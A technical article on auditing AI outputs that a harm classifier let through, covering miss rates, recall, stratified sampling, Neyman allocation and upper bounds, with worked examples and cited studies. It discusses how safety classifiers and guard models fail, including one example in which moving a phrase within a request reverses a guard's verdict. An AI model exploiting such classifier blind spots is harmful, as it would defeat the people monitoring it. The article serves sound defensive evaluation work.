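# Score-Stratified and Importance-Weighted Auditing of Outputs a Classifier Did Not Flag

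## What an audit of unflagged outputs measures, and why random sampling finds so little

Companies that offer AI systems to the public often run a harm classifier alongside them. The classifier is a second, usually smaller program that reads each output and estimates how likely it is to be harmful, for example by giving working instructions for a cyberattack or encouraging self-harm. The operator blocks the outputs that look harmful, or sends them to a moderator, and lets the rest through. In an audit of unflagged outputs, reviewers read a sample of what the classifier let pass, count the harmful outputs, and use that count to estimate how many the classifier missed in total. The statistical methods come mostly from survey sampling. Much of the practical experience comes from litigation, where lawyers must show a court that a large set of documents that software set aside as irrelevant contains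 almost nothing relevant.

The classifier's estimate takes the form of a number, the score, and the operator chooses a threshold. An output that scores at or above the threshold is flagged, and one that scores below it is unflagged. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a working case from Google DeepMind. Their probe, a small model trained on the internal states of the language model it watches, produces a score, and a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal reply. (Their probes read users' prompts rather than the model's outputs, but scores and thresholds work the same way for both.)

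An audit also has to define "flagged", because a classifier may do something milder than block. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, counts a message as flagged only when the service recommends an action, such as blocking or review by a moderator. A message that the service only records counts as not flagged. This rule makes sense for an audit too, because nobody acts on a recorded message, so it reaches its reader like any other.

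### Three rates with different denominators

An unflagged output that a correct reviewer would judge harmful is a missed failure, or in the usual statistical term a false negative. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, give the definition in symbols. Write S(x) for the score of an item x, γ for the threshold, and y(x) = 1 if x is truly positive (here, harmful). The false negatives, FN, are the items with y(x) = 1 and S(x) < γ. The true positives, TP, are the items with y(x) = 1 and S(x) ≥ γ. An auditor can then report any of these:

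$$\text{miss rate among unflagged outputs} = \frac{FN}{\text{all unflagged outputs}}$$

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{FN + TP}$$

The miss rate is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful. People often confuse it with the false negative rate, which is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier did not flag, or one minus recall. Suppose that a million unflagged outputs include 380 harmful ones, a miss rate of 0.038%. If the classifier correctly flagged another 1,520 harmful outputs, its false negative rate is 380/1,900, or 20%. If it correctly flagged only 95, its false negative rate is 380/475, or 80%. The miss rate is 0.038% in both cases, so a company could truthfully report that fewer than 0.04% of its unflagged outputs were harmful even if its classifier missed 80% of harmful outputs.

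An audit of unflagged outputs alone therefore gives the number of misses and the miss rate. To calculate recall, the auditor also needs to know how many flagged outputs were actually harmful. The classifier's own logs cannot replace either measurement, because a filter that blocks 2% of traffic may be catching nearly every failure or hardly any. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, notes that the shares of traffic a filter allows and blocks do not give its error rates, and that measuring those rates requires examples with known labels or independently adjudicated samples.

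Even careful researchers need several sentences to explain which rate they mean. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health AI, distinguishes the misses among sessions that a second AI judge had flagged, the number of those misses in the whole audit sample, and an upper bound for the whole population of conversations. Only the upper bound comes from a random sample. The researchers drew 600 conversations without regard to what the classifier or the judge had decided, and clinicians reviewed them blind. The other two figures depend on the judge, so they leave out any conversation that both the judge and the classifier missed.

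### Which outputs belong to the population

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to define the population it represents. The hardest outputs to place are those that a person or system flagged and then cleared. Legal document review shows how many misses this group can contain. In such a review, software usually ranks a collection by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top, code each document as responsive (relevant to the other side's request) or not, and stop when responsive documents become scarce. The unread documents form the "null set". Lawyers call the share of these that are responsive the elusion rate, which is the miss rate among unflagged outputs.

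Lawyers have often estimated recall from a sample of the null set alone. Douglas Forrest works through a hypothetical case in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, with five million documents and a separate sample from each group:

| Group of documents | Size | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, coded responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
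| Read, coded not responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read (null set) | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

With only the null-set sample, the lawyers assume the 250,000 coded documents are coded correctly, add the estimated 80,000 misses, and report recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had looked at most of the missing documents and coded them wrongly, so those documents were never in the null set.

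The numbers in that example are invented, but a real review showed the same gap. In a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, Keeling, Mangum, Nelson and Reiss describe a review whose elusion sample contained no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert's blinded review of a random sample from the entire collection put recall at 64%. Both results can be true because the elusion sample could not contain a document that a reviewer had wrongly rejected. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for one review platform, says that validation "does not check for human error". In litigation against Uber and in litigation over insulin prices, courts refused proposals to validate with an elusion sample alone and required samples of the documents that reviewers had already coded.

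AI safeguards create the same middle group. Kramár and colleagues use a probe to decide the cases it scores very low or very high, and send the rest to a language model that takes more compute. In one configuration, the language model handled about 8% of all cases. If the same arrangement screened outputs, it would pass some that the probe had scored as suspicious and the language model then cleared. Human moderators also pass such outputs when they reverse a flag. Because these outputs have already looked suspicious once, failures are probably more common among them than among outputs that scored near zero (40% against 2% in Forrest's example).

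An auditor who wants to know what reached users should therefore include the cleared outputs, but sample them as a separate group. Combining them with the unflagged outputs counts moderators' mistakes as the classifier's, and leaving them out repeats the lawyers' error. Where the clearing is automatic, the auditor may reasonably treat the whole cascade as one classifier and count whatever it finally lets through as unflagged, but keeping the group separate is still useful, at least for showing which stage failed.

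The definition also needs a time period, a unit (a single reply or a whole conversation) and a decision about whether all units count equally. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, and notes that the share depends on whether each video counts once or in proportion to its views. Similarly, a harmful reply that a thousand people saw is one miss if every reply counts equally, and a thousand if replies are weighted by views.

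### One million outputs and 2,000 reviews

In this example, a classifier has left one million outputs unflagged. None of them was cleared after an earlier flag, and each counts once. Before sampling, the auditor divides them by score into three groups, called strata. The auditor can review 2,000 outputs, and the reviewers make no mistakes. The last two columns show the expected results of a simple random sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection.

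| Stratum | Outputs | Share that are failures | Missed failures | Expected reviews | Expected misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near the threshold | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20 | 0.40 |
| B: middle scores | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 180 | 0.18 |
| C: low scores | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 1,800 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.038% | 380 | 2,000 | 0.76 |

The auditor, who does not know the failure columns, should find fewer than one miss on average. The chance of finding none is (1 − 0.00038)^2,000, or about 47%. Stratum A contains more than half of the misses but gets only about 20 of the reviews, and 1,800 reviews go to outputs with a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

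Each miss found stands for 500, because the sample is one five-hundredth of the population. So the estimated total can only be 0, 500, 1,000 and so on. The average over many repeated samples would be right, at 380, but the auditor has a single sample, and its standard error is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.00038 \times 0.99962}{2{,}000}} \approx 436 \text{ misses},$$

which is larger than the total it is supposed to measure.

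Adding reviews improves the estimate slowly. Liu says that keeping relative error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 positive labels, and reports that YouTube's uniform samples for its rarer policies usually contained no violations. At a rate of 0.038%, finding a hundred misses would take about 263,000 reviews, which is over a quarter of the population and some 130 times the budget. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same obstacle for automated scanners that search records of AI agents' test runs for rule violations. The only count that matters for estimating a scanner's recall is the number of labeled true violations. Random sampling easily finds enough of these when violations are common, but the paper observes that they are usually rare, since common ones would presumably have been noticed already.

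### What a clean sample proves

The most likely single result in the example is finding no harmful outputs, and it is easy to misread. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples from a large, sparse set may contain no relevant documents and so misleadingly suggest perfect recall. Suppose again that the classifier correctly flagged 1,520 harmful outputs, so that its true recall is 80%. About 47% of the time, the random-sample auditor would find no misses and report 100% recall. About 36% of the time, the auditor would find one miss and report 75%, and otherwise the auditor would report 60% or lower.

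Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only a best estimate have a perverse incentive to sample less. In the example, reviewing 500 outputs instead of 2,000 raises the chance of a clean sample from 47% to 83%.

The remedy is to report an upper bound. If the true miss rate is q, the chance that n random reviews all come back clean is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would have made a clean sample rarer still. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the calculation to false alarms in the detection of AI-written text, gives the solution as

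$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so unless the sample is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and credited the formula to Hanley.

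For 2,000 clean reviews, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is about 1,500 misses in a million outputs (the exact formula gives 1,497). This bound is correct but weak, because it is nearly four times the true figure of 380. The rule also means an auditor can't get a better result by reviewing less, since 500 clean reviews would give a bound of about 6,000 misses. Lowering the bound to 380 would take about 7,900 reviews without a single miss, but a sample of that size would contain three misses on average and would have none only one time in twenty.

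For the bound to hold, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* requires that the auditor fix the sample size before seeing any results and that the reviews be independent. An auditor who wants to stop when the results look good needs a different procedure. Reading 20 replies in each of 100 conversations does not count as 2,000 independent reviews.

Finding a few relevant items also leaves the total uncertain. The law firm Sidley summarises a dispute in which one side sampled almost 2,400 documents from a null set of about 660,000 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The special master, the court-appointed official overseeing the exchange of documents, estimated from this rate that about 530 relevant documents were still in the pile. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two finds, and an exact 95% interval runs from roughly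 70 to 2,000.

### Unequal sampling and its origins

Instead of spending 90% of the reviews in stratum C, the auditor can sample the strata at different rates, heavily where failures are likely and lightly elsewhere, and correct for the imbalance by weighting the results. Each output has a known inclusion probability, the chance that the design selects it for review, and each reviewed output gets a weight equal to one divided by that probability. If the auditor reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in stratum A, each has an inclusion probability of one in ten and a weight of ten. The reviewers can expect to find 20 misses there instead of 0.4, and with a weight of ten each, those 20 represent the stratum's 200. An output from a lightly sampled stratum has a much larger weight because it represents many more unreviewed outputs. Adding up the weights of all the failures found gives an estimate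 of the total that is right on average, as the estimate from the simple random sample was, but is based on many more failures.

The idea of sampling some units at higher rates than others comes from survey statistics. Arthur Bowley had described stratified samples in which each stratum's share of the sample matches its share of the population. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, wrote of that restriction, "I do not think that [it] is necessary". In 1943, Hansen and Hurwitz, at the US Census Bureau, worked out how to estimate from units drawn with unequal probabilities when the same unit can be drawn more than once. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, did the same for samples in which no unit repeats, using a weighted sum now called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Rao and Fuller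 (2017), in *Sample survey theory and methods*, point out that Tchuprow had derived Neyman's rule for dividing a sample among strata in 1923, and that Narain had proposed the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in 1951.

de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, state the condition on which all of this rests: the inclusion probabilities must be known, and none of them may be zero. An auditor who skips the low-scoring outputs altogether, on the ground that the classifier is surely right about them, has given 900,000 outputs in the example a probability of zero. The 90 misses among them then drop out of the estimate, and no reweighting of the other strata can bring them back.

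## Choosing what to stratify on

In the worked example, the gain from unequal sampling depends on how steeply the failure rate falls as the classifier's score drops, from 2% near the threshold to 0.01% among the low scores. If the failure rate were 0.038% in every stratum, oversampling stratum A would find no more misses than sampling at random. The auditor therefore needs to stratify on a variable with which the failure rate changes, and the classifier's score is only one candidate.

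### What the variable must do

The auditor must know the variable's value for every unflagged output before drawing the sample, because the weights are calculated from the number of outputs in each stratum. The variable should also separate outputs by their chance of being a missed failure. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues face a similar problem in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, where they check how well a large language model (LLM) judges whether documents are relevant to a search. Their ideal stratification would put the LLM's correct and wrong judgements in separate strata.

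Stratifying on a variable that separates outputs poorly wastes reviews and can make the estimate very imprecise, but it does not bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about stratifying a model's answers by its reported confidence. The confidence is used only to divide the population, while random sampling and weighting keep the estimate unbiased.

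Getting a value for every output can take a long time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measures the speed of two guard models, which are classifiers that check what users ask a language model and what it replies. One writes out its reasoning first and takes about 10 seconds per verdict on a single graphics processor, and the other takes 68 milliseconds. Scoring a million outputs one at a time would take about 117 days with the first and 19 hours with the second.

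### The classifier's own score

The operator already has the audited classifier's score, and stratifying on it sometimes works well. The faster guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities roughly match how often it is right. Its error rate was 17.2% on all cases but 5.5% on the half it was most confident about, so about 84% of its errors were in the less confident half.

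Other classifiers do much worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. One model, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items. Yet it had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy of the five models Hu ranked, at 0.127, so an auditor who compared them on overall calibration would have trusted its scores the most. Its gap was 0.063 on harmless items but 0.310 on harmful ones. Excluding the half of the items on which it was least confident cut its error rate only from about 32% to 25%, so that half contained roughly 62% of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

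Recalibrating the score doesn't help. The usual method, temperature scaling, rescales all of a model's confidence levels by one fitted number. Hu found that this made the levels much more accurate, but it doesn't change the order of the outputs, so strata made from the top 1% and the next 9% of scores would contain the same outputs as before.

The classifier misses some harmful outputs because it finds little sign of harm in them, and these get low scores. In one of Hu's examples, OLMo-2-7B passed a statement, free of slurs and profanity, that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much guard models can depend on surface cues. In its example, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could reverse the verdict. A harmful output that lacks the cues a classifier relies on can score as low as an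 ordinary harmless one, and then no score band will single it out.

A score can rank all traffic well and still fail to rank the outputs the classifier did not flag. People usually judge a score on all traffic, for example by the chance that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful outputs and almost no harmless ones, and its score is pure noise below the threshold. The flagged harmful outputs outrank nearly every harmless output, and the other 20% outrank a random harmless output about half the time, so the overall figure is about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. Among the unflagged outputs, which are the only ones this audit samples, the figure is 50%.

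Merlo and colleagues' results point the same way. They tested which features predicted an LLM's errors, using a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. The label that the LLM had assigned scored between 0.21 and 0.62, depending on the LLM and the document collection, and the probability it gave to that label scored only between 0.03 and 0.26. In an audit of unflagged outputs, every output has the same label, so the better predictor is gone. (A classifier with more than two grades, such as one that can record a message without recommending action, keeps some of it.)

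Many outputs can also have the same score. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, so nearly everything it passed would fall into a single stratum. An auditor can check for this in minutes, without human labels, by counting how many unflagged outputs share each score.

### Second models, disagreement and descriptive scores

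Another option is to run a second classifier or an LLM judge over the unflagged outputs and sample heavily from the ones it flags. This is the same as sampling where the two models disagree, because the first classifier flagged none of these outputs. A graded rating from the second model is more useful than a yes or no because it can also rank the outputs that neither model flagged.

A second model helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) tested this in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, using 898 GitHub conversations, 202 of which people had already labelled toxic. They had Ministral, a small LLM, label all 898, then compared ways of predicting which of its labels were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

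| How conversations were chosen for review | Chosen | Errors among them | All errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral's stated confidence below 9 out of 10 | 15 | 6 | 42 | 14% |
| Model trained on confidence and label | 101 | 24 | 42 | 57% |
| Disagreement with a second LLM | 87 | 4 | 78 | 5% |
| Model trained on eight descriptive scores | 80 | 54 | 78 | 69% |

Selecting conversations on which the two LLMs disagreed found fewer of Ministral's errors than random selection would have. There are only two labels, so exactly one LLM was wrong in each of the 87 disagreements. Qwen, the second LLM, was wrong in 83 and Ministral in 4, whereas 87 conversations picked at random would have contained seven or eight of Ministral's errors. Although the LLMs came from different developers, they got the same prompt, and Qwen gave the same wrong answer on Ministral's other 74 errors.

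The confidence threshold failed in a different way, by missing most of the errors. Ministral rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for all but 15 conversations. Those 15 were worth reading, because 40% of their labels were wrong, compared with about 5% overall. But 36 of the 42 errors were among the other 883 conversations, where the confidence rating was almost no help in finding them.

In the most successful method, Ministral rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as hostility towards a person, harsh criticism of code, rising tension and signs of agreement. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, was then trained to predict from these ratings which labels were wrong. It relied mostly on rising tension and subtle criticism. It made little use of open hostility towards a person, presumably because Ministral rarely mislabels a plain insult. Adding Ministral's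 confidence and its label to the eight ratings made the predictions slightly worse.

These percentages are not directly comparable. The first two rows are based on 42 errors and the others on 78, probably because the confidence ratings came from a separate prompt. The random forests also learned from human labels, which the simple threshold and the second LLM did not use. The errors include both toxic conversations that Ministral called harmless and harmless ones that it called toxic, and only the first kind corresponds to a missed failure.

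The researchers later used the eight-score model to select 1,874 of 124,757 new conversations for review. Reviewers changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic, so most of the errors found were misses. But only 9% of the selected conversations had a wrong label, compared with 68% in the test. Toxic conversations made up 22% of the test set and less than 1% of the new one, which probably explains much of the drop. The selection was still useful, because errors were far rarer in a sample of 5,000 conversations that the model had not selected.

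### A case where uncertainty found the error

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, had more luck with a model's uncertainty. They searched five million Texas police reports of road crashes for mentions of a pregnant person. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a model then gave each of these a probability, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as a pregnancy. To check the model, coders read a sample that covered the uncertain middle far more densely than either end:

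| Model's probability | Reports | Read | Share read | Misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or below | 1,467 | 25 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 20.5% | 1 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 2.0% | 0 |

The only miss was in the middle band, as expected. All five cases in which two coders gave opposite answers were also in that band, where the model was unsure. But one miss is weak evidence, and the 25 clean reports from the low band are compatible with a miss rate there of up to 11%, or about 165 missed reports.

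This sample also came entirely from reports that the keyword search had flagged. A report with none of the keywords corresponds to an unflagged output. Rafe and Das used the model as a second opinion on these reports, running it on about 499,000 of them chosen at random. It marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy, and of the 42 that coders judged, 14 did. Coders reading at random would have had to read more than 30,000 reports for each one they found. Unlike Ministral and Qwen, a keyword search and a trained model evidently fail on different cases. Running the model on a random tenth of the reports, rather than on all five million, also saved computing time, and an auditor with a slow judge could do the same.

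The researchers then checked whether the model had missed any pregnancies in the keyword-free reports. They read 1,446 reports that it had rejected, including all 546 with a probability of 0.10 or more, and found no pregnancies. The model had given 456,920 reports its lowest possible score, leaving "no gradient to sample along", so they searched those reports by term instead of score, using 27 further terms such as "prenatal" and "midwife". Two reports matched, and neither described a pregnancy.

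Finding a stated pregnancy in a crash report is much easier than judging toxicity, which depends on tone and context. That may be why the model's uncertainty was informative for the crash reports and Ministral's stated confidence was not.

### Harm categories and user reports

A classifier can miss nearly all harm that its policy doesn't list. Hu found that ShieldGemma, a classifier whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 categories. If these misses score as low as harmless outputs, a stratum for the uncovered categories will reveal them even though score bands will not.

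An output has a harm category only once someone has judged it harmful, and nobody has judged the unflagged outputs. The auditor therefore has to stratify on a proxy known for every output, such as the topic of the user's request, the language, or the product the output came from. These proxies separate failures from harmless outputs less sharply than harm categories would, because most conversations about even sensitive topics, such as medicines or computer security, are harmless.

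Category strata also ensure that the audit reaches every category, although coverage alone doesn't find many failures. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* grouped transcripts by benchmark and by whether an automated scanner had flagged them, and aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Its target of 100 confirmed violations was still difficult to reach. Stratifying by category helps more when a second judge is reliable on some categories and poor on others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that stratifying human review saves the most work in this case, because people can concentrate on the areas where the LLM predicts their ratings badly.

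User reports take little effort to collect, and a reported output is much more likely than average to be a real failure. The auditor also knows which outputs have been reported when drawing the sample. The reported outputs usually form a stratum small enough to read in full. But the absence of a report is only weak evidence that an output is fine. Someone who asked for help with a cyberattack and got it will not complain, so the unreported stratum still holds most misses of that kind and needs to be divided further by some other variable.

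### Crossing score with category

An auditor can combine variables, so that each stratum is, for example, a score band within a topic. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) combined four variables in record linkage, where software decides whether two records describe the same person and clerks check a sample of its decisions. Its strata crossed ten score bands with the pattern of matching fields, the ambiguity of the record and the person's gender. The estimated match rates were accurate when clerks reviewed about 23% of some 478,000 pairs. At about 7%, the overall error roughly doubled, accuracy fell most in the middle score bands, and the sample became less representative by gender and matching pattern.

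Even that reduced budget was large for an AI audit. Seven per cent of a million outputs is 70,000 reviews, and the auditor in the example can do only 2,000. Crossing ten score bands with 14 harm categories would give 140 strata with about 14 reviews each. It makes more sense to cross variables only where the second one is likely to change the failure rate, for instance by separating topics outside the classifier's policy from other low-scoring outputs.

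### Testing a candidate on past misses

An auditor who has labelled outputs from earlier audits can use them to test candidate features. Merlo and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature to predict whether the LLM's label was right, then compared the fits. The best features were much the same across three LLMs and three document collections, which suggests that a test on old data can guide a new audit.

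A simpler test is to rank the outputs by the candidate variable and see what share of past misses falls near the top. In the worked example, the top 1% by score contains 53% of the misses and the top 10% contains 76%. With a useless variable, those shares would be about 1% and 10%. If the earlier audit sampled some outputs more heavily than others, each miss must be counted using its sampling weight. If the candidate is itself a trained model, the test must use misses that were not used to train it.

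The test is circular if the past misses were found through the old score. Suppose last year's auditors read only stratum A, the outputs nearest the threshold, and found 20 misses. All the known misses are then in the top 1% by score, so the score appears to capture 100% of misses, when the true figure is 53%. The result would be 100% even if the low-scoring outputs contained ten thousand misses. The test also underrates alternatives, such as a judge that could find the misses in stratum C, because nobody has recorded those misses.

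A fair test needs failures found without using the score, such as those from a random sample, from investigated incidents, or from testers who provoke harmful outputs and then check which ones the classifier passes. To avoid circularity, Rahman and colleagues built their eight-score model on conversations that earlier researchers had labelled. They also tried it on 314 conversations from another study, where it picked out 10 of Ministral's 17 errors. Such collections are also biased. That study had looked for threads that project maintainers had locked as "too heated" or had criticised for someone's attitude, which probably favours open quarrels over quiet condescension. An auditor with several sources of past misses should therefore test each candidate score on them separately, and be wary of one that does well only on misses it was used to find.

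## Setting the strata and dividing the review budget

After choosing a variable, the auditor must decide where to cut it into strata and how many of the 2,000 reviews to give each stratum. The second decision is easier to make first, because good boundaries depend on it. We start with strata A, B and C from the worked example and assume for now, unrealistically, that the auditor knows their failure rates.

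### Neyman allocation

Write N_h for the number of outputs in stratum h, p_h for the share of them that are failures, and n_h for the number of reviews there. If reviewers find x_h failures, the auditor estimates that the stratum contains N_h × x_h/n_h. The share x_h/n_h has variance p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, and multiplying it by N_h multiplies the variance by N_h². Because the auditor samples each stratum independently, the variances add up:

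$$V = \sum_h \frac{N_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h} = \sum_h \frac{w_h^2}{n_h}, \qquad w_h = N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

(This leaves out a small correction for sampling without replacement, which matters only when the auditor reviews much of a stratum.)

The task is to choose the n_h that make V smallest while adding up to the budget n. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, look at one review at a time. One more review in stratum h lowers V by

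$$w_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h} - \frac{1}{n_h+1}\right) = \frac{w_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}.$$

If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review to the first lowers V. At the best allocation no such move is left, so the reductions are about equal, and that requires w_h/n_h to be about the same in every stratum. Hence

$$n_h = n\,\frac{w_h}{\sum_g w_g},$$

which is Neyman allocation. Morikawa and colleagues also show that handing out the reviews one by one, each to the stratum where it helps most, gives the best possible whole-number allocation. The procedure is the same as the Huntington–Hill method, by which the United States divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

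In the example, w_h is 1,400 in A, 2,845 in B and 9,000 in C, so the strata get 211, 430 and 1,359 reviews. Simple random sampling would put about 20 reviews in A and 1,800 in C. One more review would then lower V by about 4,670 in A and by 25 in C. Under Neyman allocation, one more review lowers V by about 44 in any stratum. Stratum C has the lowest failure rate but still gets two-thirds of the reviews because it is so large.

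If each review in stratum h takes time c_h, the optimal n_h is proportional to w_h/√c_h. So if the borderline outputs in stratum A took four times as long to judge as those in B and C, the number of reviews in A would fall by half relative to the numbers in B and C.

### The square-root rule

Liu applies the same reasoning to single items, which suits an auditor who wants to use a continuous score directly. Let r_i be the expected failure rate at output i's score and π_i its inclusion probability. A failure found there has weight 1/π_i, and the part of the variance that depends on the design is, in expectation, the sum of r_i/π_i over all outputs. To minimise that sum while the π_i add up to n, add a Lagrange multiplier κ for the budget and set the derivative for each output to zero:

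$$-\frac{r_i}{\pi_i^2} + \kappa = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_i = \sqrt{r_i/\kappa} \;\propto\; \sqrt{r_i}.$$

The sampling rate is therefore proportional to the square root of the expected failure rate. Outputs in stratum A are 200 times as likely to be failures as those in C, so the rule samples them at about 14 times the rate. If the auditor weights outputs by views, the sampling rate is also proportional to the number of views. A reply with 100 times the views of another with the same score is then 100 times as likely to be sampled, up to the point where its selection is certain.

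For rare failures, Liu's rule is nearly the same as Neyman allocation, because 1 − p_h is almost 1. The two rules differ when failures are common. Neyman's factor, √(p_h(1 − p_h)), peaks at a failure rate of 50% and then falls, since one review is enough to measure a stratum in which every output is a failure. Liu's factor, √p_h, keeps rising because it is meant for a simple weighted sum, which also varies with how many outputs happen to be drawn at each score. Dividing by the number actually reviewed in each stratum removes that extra variation. The difference between the rules could matter for outputs that moderators cleared. At the 40% failure rate in Forrest's legal example, Neyman's factor is 0.49 and Liu's is 0.63.

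Under Liu's formula, sampling in proportion to the failure rate itself is exactly as imprecise as uniform sampling. If R is the expected total of missed failures, then π_i = n r_i/R, and each of the N terms r_i/π_i equals R/n, so the sum is NR/n. Uniform sampling, with π_i = n/N, also gives NR/n. In the example, sampling in proportion to the rate would put about 1,053 reviews in A and 474 in each of B and C. Reviewers could expect to find about 22 misses instead of 0.76, but the standard error would still be 436.

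An extra review reduces the variance by roughly the chance that it finds a failure, times the square of that failure's weight. With uniform sampling, every weight is 500, and a review in A reduces the variance 200 times as much as one in C. Sampling in proportion to the failure rate lowers the weight in A to 9.5 and raises it in C to 1,900, so a review in C reduces the variance 200 times as much as one in A. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the failure rate gives weights between these two cases, and a review then reduces the variance equally in both strata.

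Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put all these choices on one scale in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. They work at Waymo, where reviewers look through simulated drives for rare events such as a self-driving car causing congestion. Their sampling rate is proportional to r^γ, where γ = 0 is uniform sampling and γ = ½ is optimal. They call values below ½ defensive and values above ½ greedy. Under Liu's formula, the variance is symmetric around ½, so γ = 0.9 is no more precise than γ = 0.1, and any value above 1 is worse than uniform sampling.

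### Three designs compared

An auditor under pressure to show results may well go above 1. The third design below puts 80% of the reviews in the stratum nearest the threshold.

| Design | Reviews in A, B, C | Expected misses found | Weight of a miss in A, B, C | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20, 180, 1,800 | 0.76 | 500, 500, 500 | 436 |
| Neyman | 211, 430, 1,359 | 4.8 | 47, 209, 662 | 296 |
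| Crowded | 1,600, 300, 100 | 32 | 6.25, 300, 9,000 | 915 |

The crowded design finds the most failures by far but gives the worst estimate of how many there are. Its audit yield is about 42 times that of uniform sampling, but its standard error is more than twice as large, and a random sample of about 450 outputs would be just as precise. The 100 reviews in stratum C account for 97% of the estimate's variance.

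*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a compact formula for what a wrong allocation costs. If a stratum's share of the reviews is a_h and its optimal share is a_h*, the variance exceeds the minimum by the factor

$$\frac{V(a)}{V(a^*)} = \sum_h \frac{(a_h^*)^2}{a_h}.$$

For the crowded design this is 9.6, so it would need about 19,000 reviews to match the precision Neyman allocation achieves with 2,000. Giving a stratum too many reviews wastes some of them, but as a stratum's share a_h approaches zero, the total number of reviews needed to match that precision grows without limit.

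The standard error does not show how the crowded audit would usually turn out. About 73% of the time, reviewers would find misses only in stratum A, and the estimate would be near 200, roughly half the true 380. About 1% of the time, they would find a miss in C, which alone adds 9,000. These errors cancel over many audits, but an auditor who runs only one will most likely report about half the true number, and the 30 or so confirmed misses will make that estimate look reliable. In one analysis of real data by Chen and colleagues, 38 events of one category, all with small weights, gave a rescaled rate of 231, and a single heavily weighted event of another category raised the combined rate to 385.

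Neyman allocation reduces the chance of finding no misses from 47% under uniform sampling to under 1%, and its estimate is as precise as one from about 4,300 uniformly sampled reviews. The standard error of 296 is still large relative to the total of 380, but no other division of 2,000 reviews among these three strata would make it smaller.

### Guessing the failure rates

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the p_h, which the audit is meant to estimate. In practice the auditor has to guess them, but because of the square root, a bad guess usually has a fairly small effect on the allocation. If the guess for stratum C is a quarter of the true failure rate, C gets 1,029 reviews instead of 1,359, and the standard error rises only from 296 to 312. But if the guess is a hundred times too low, C gets only 350 reviews and the standard error is 492, which is worse than with uniform sampling.

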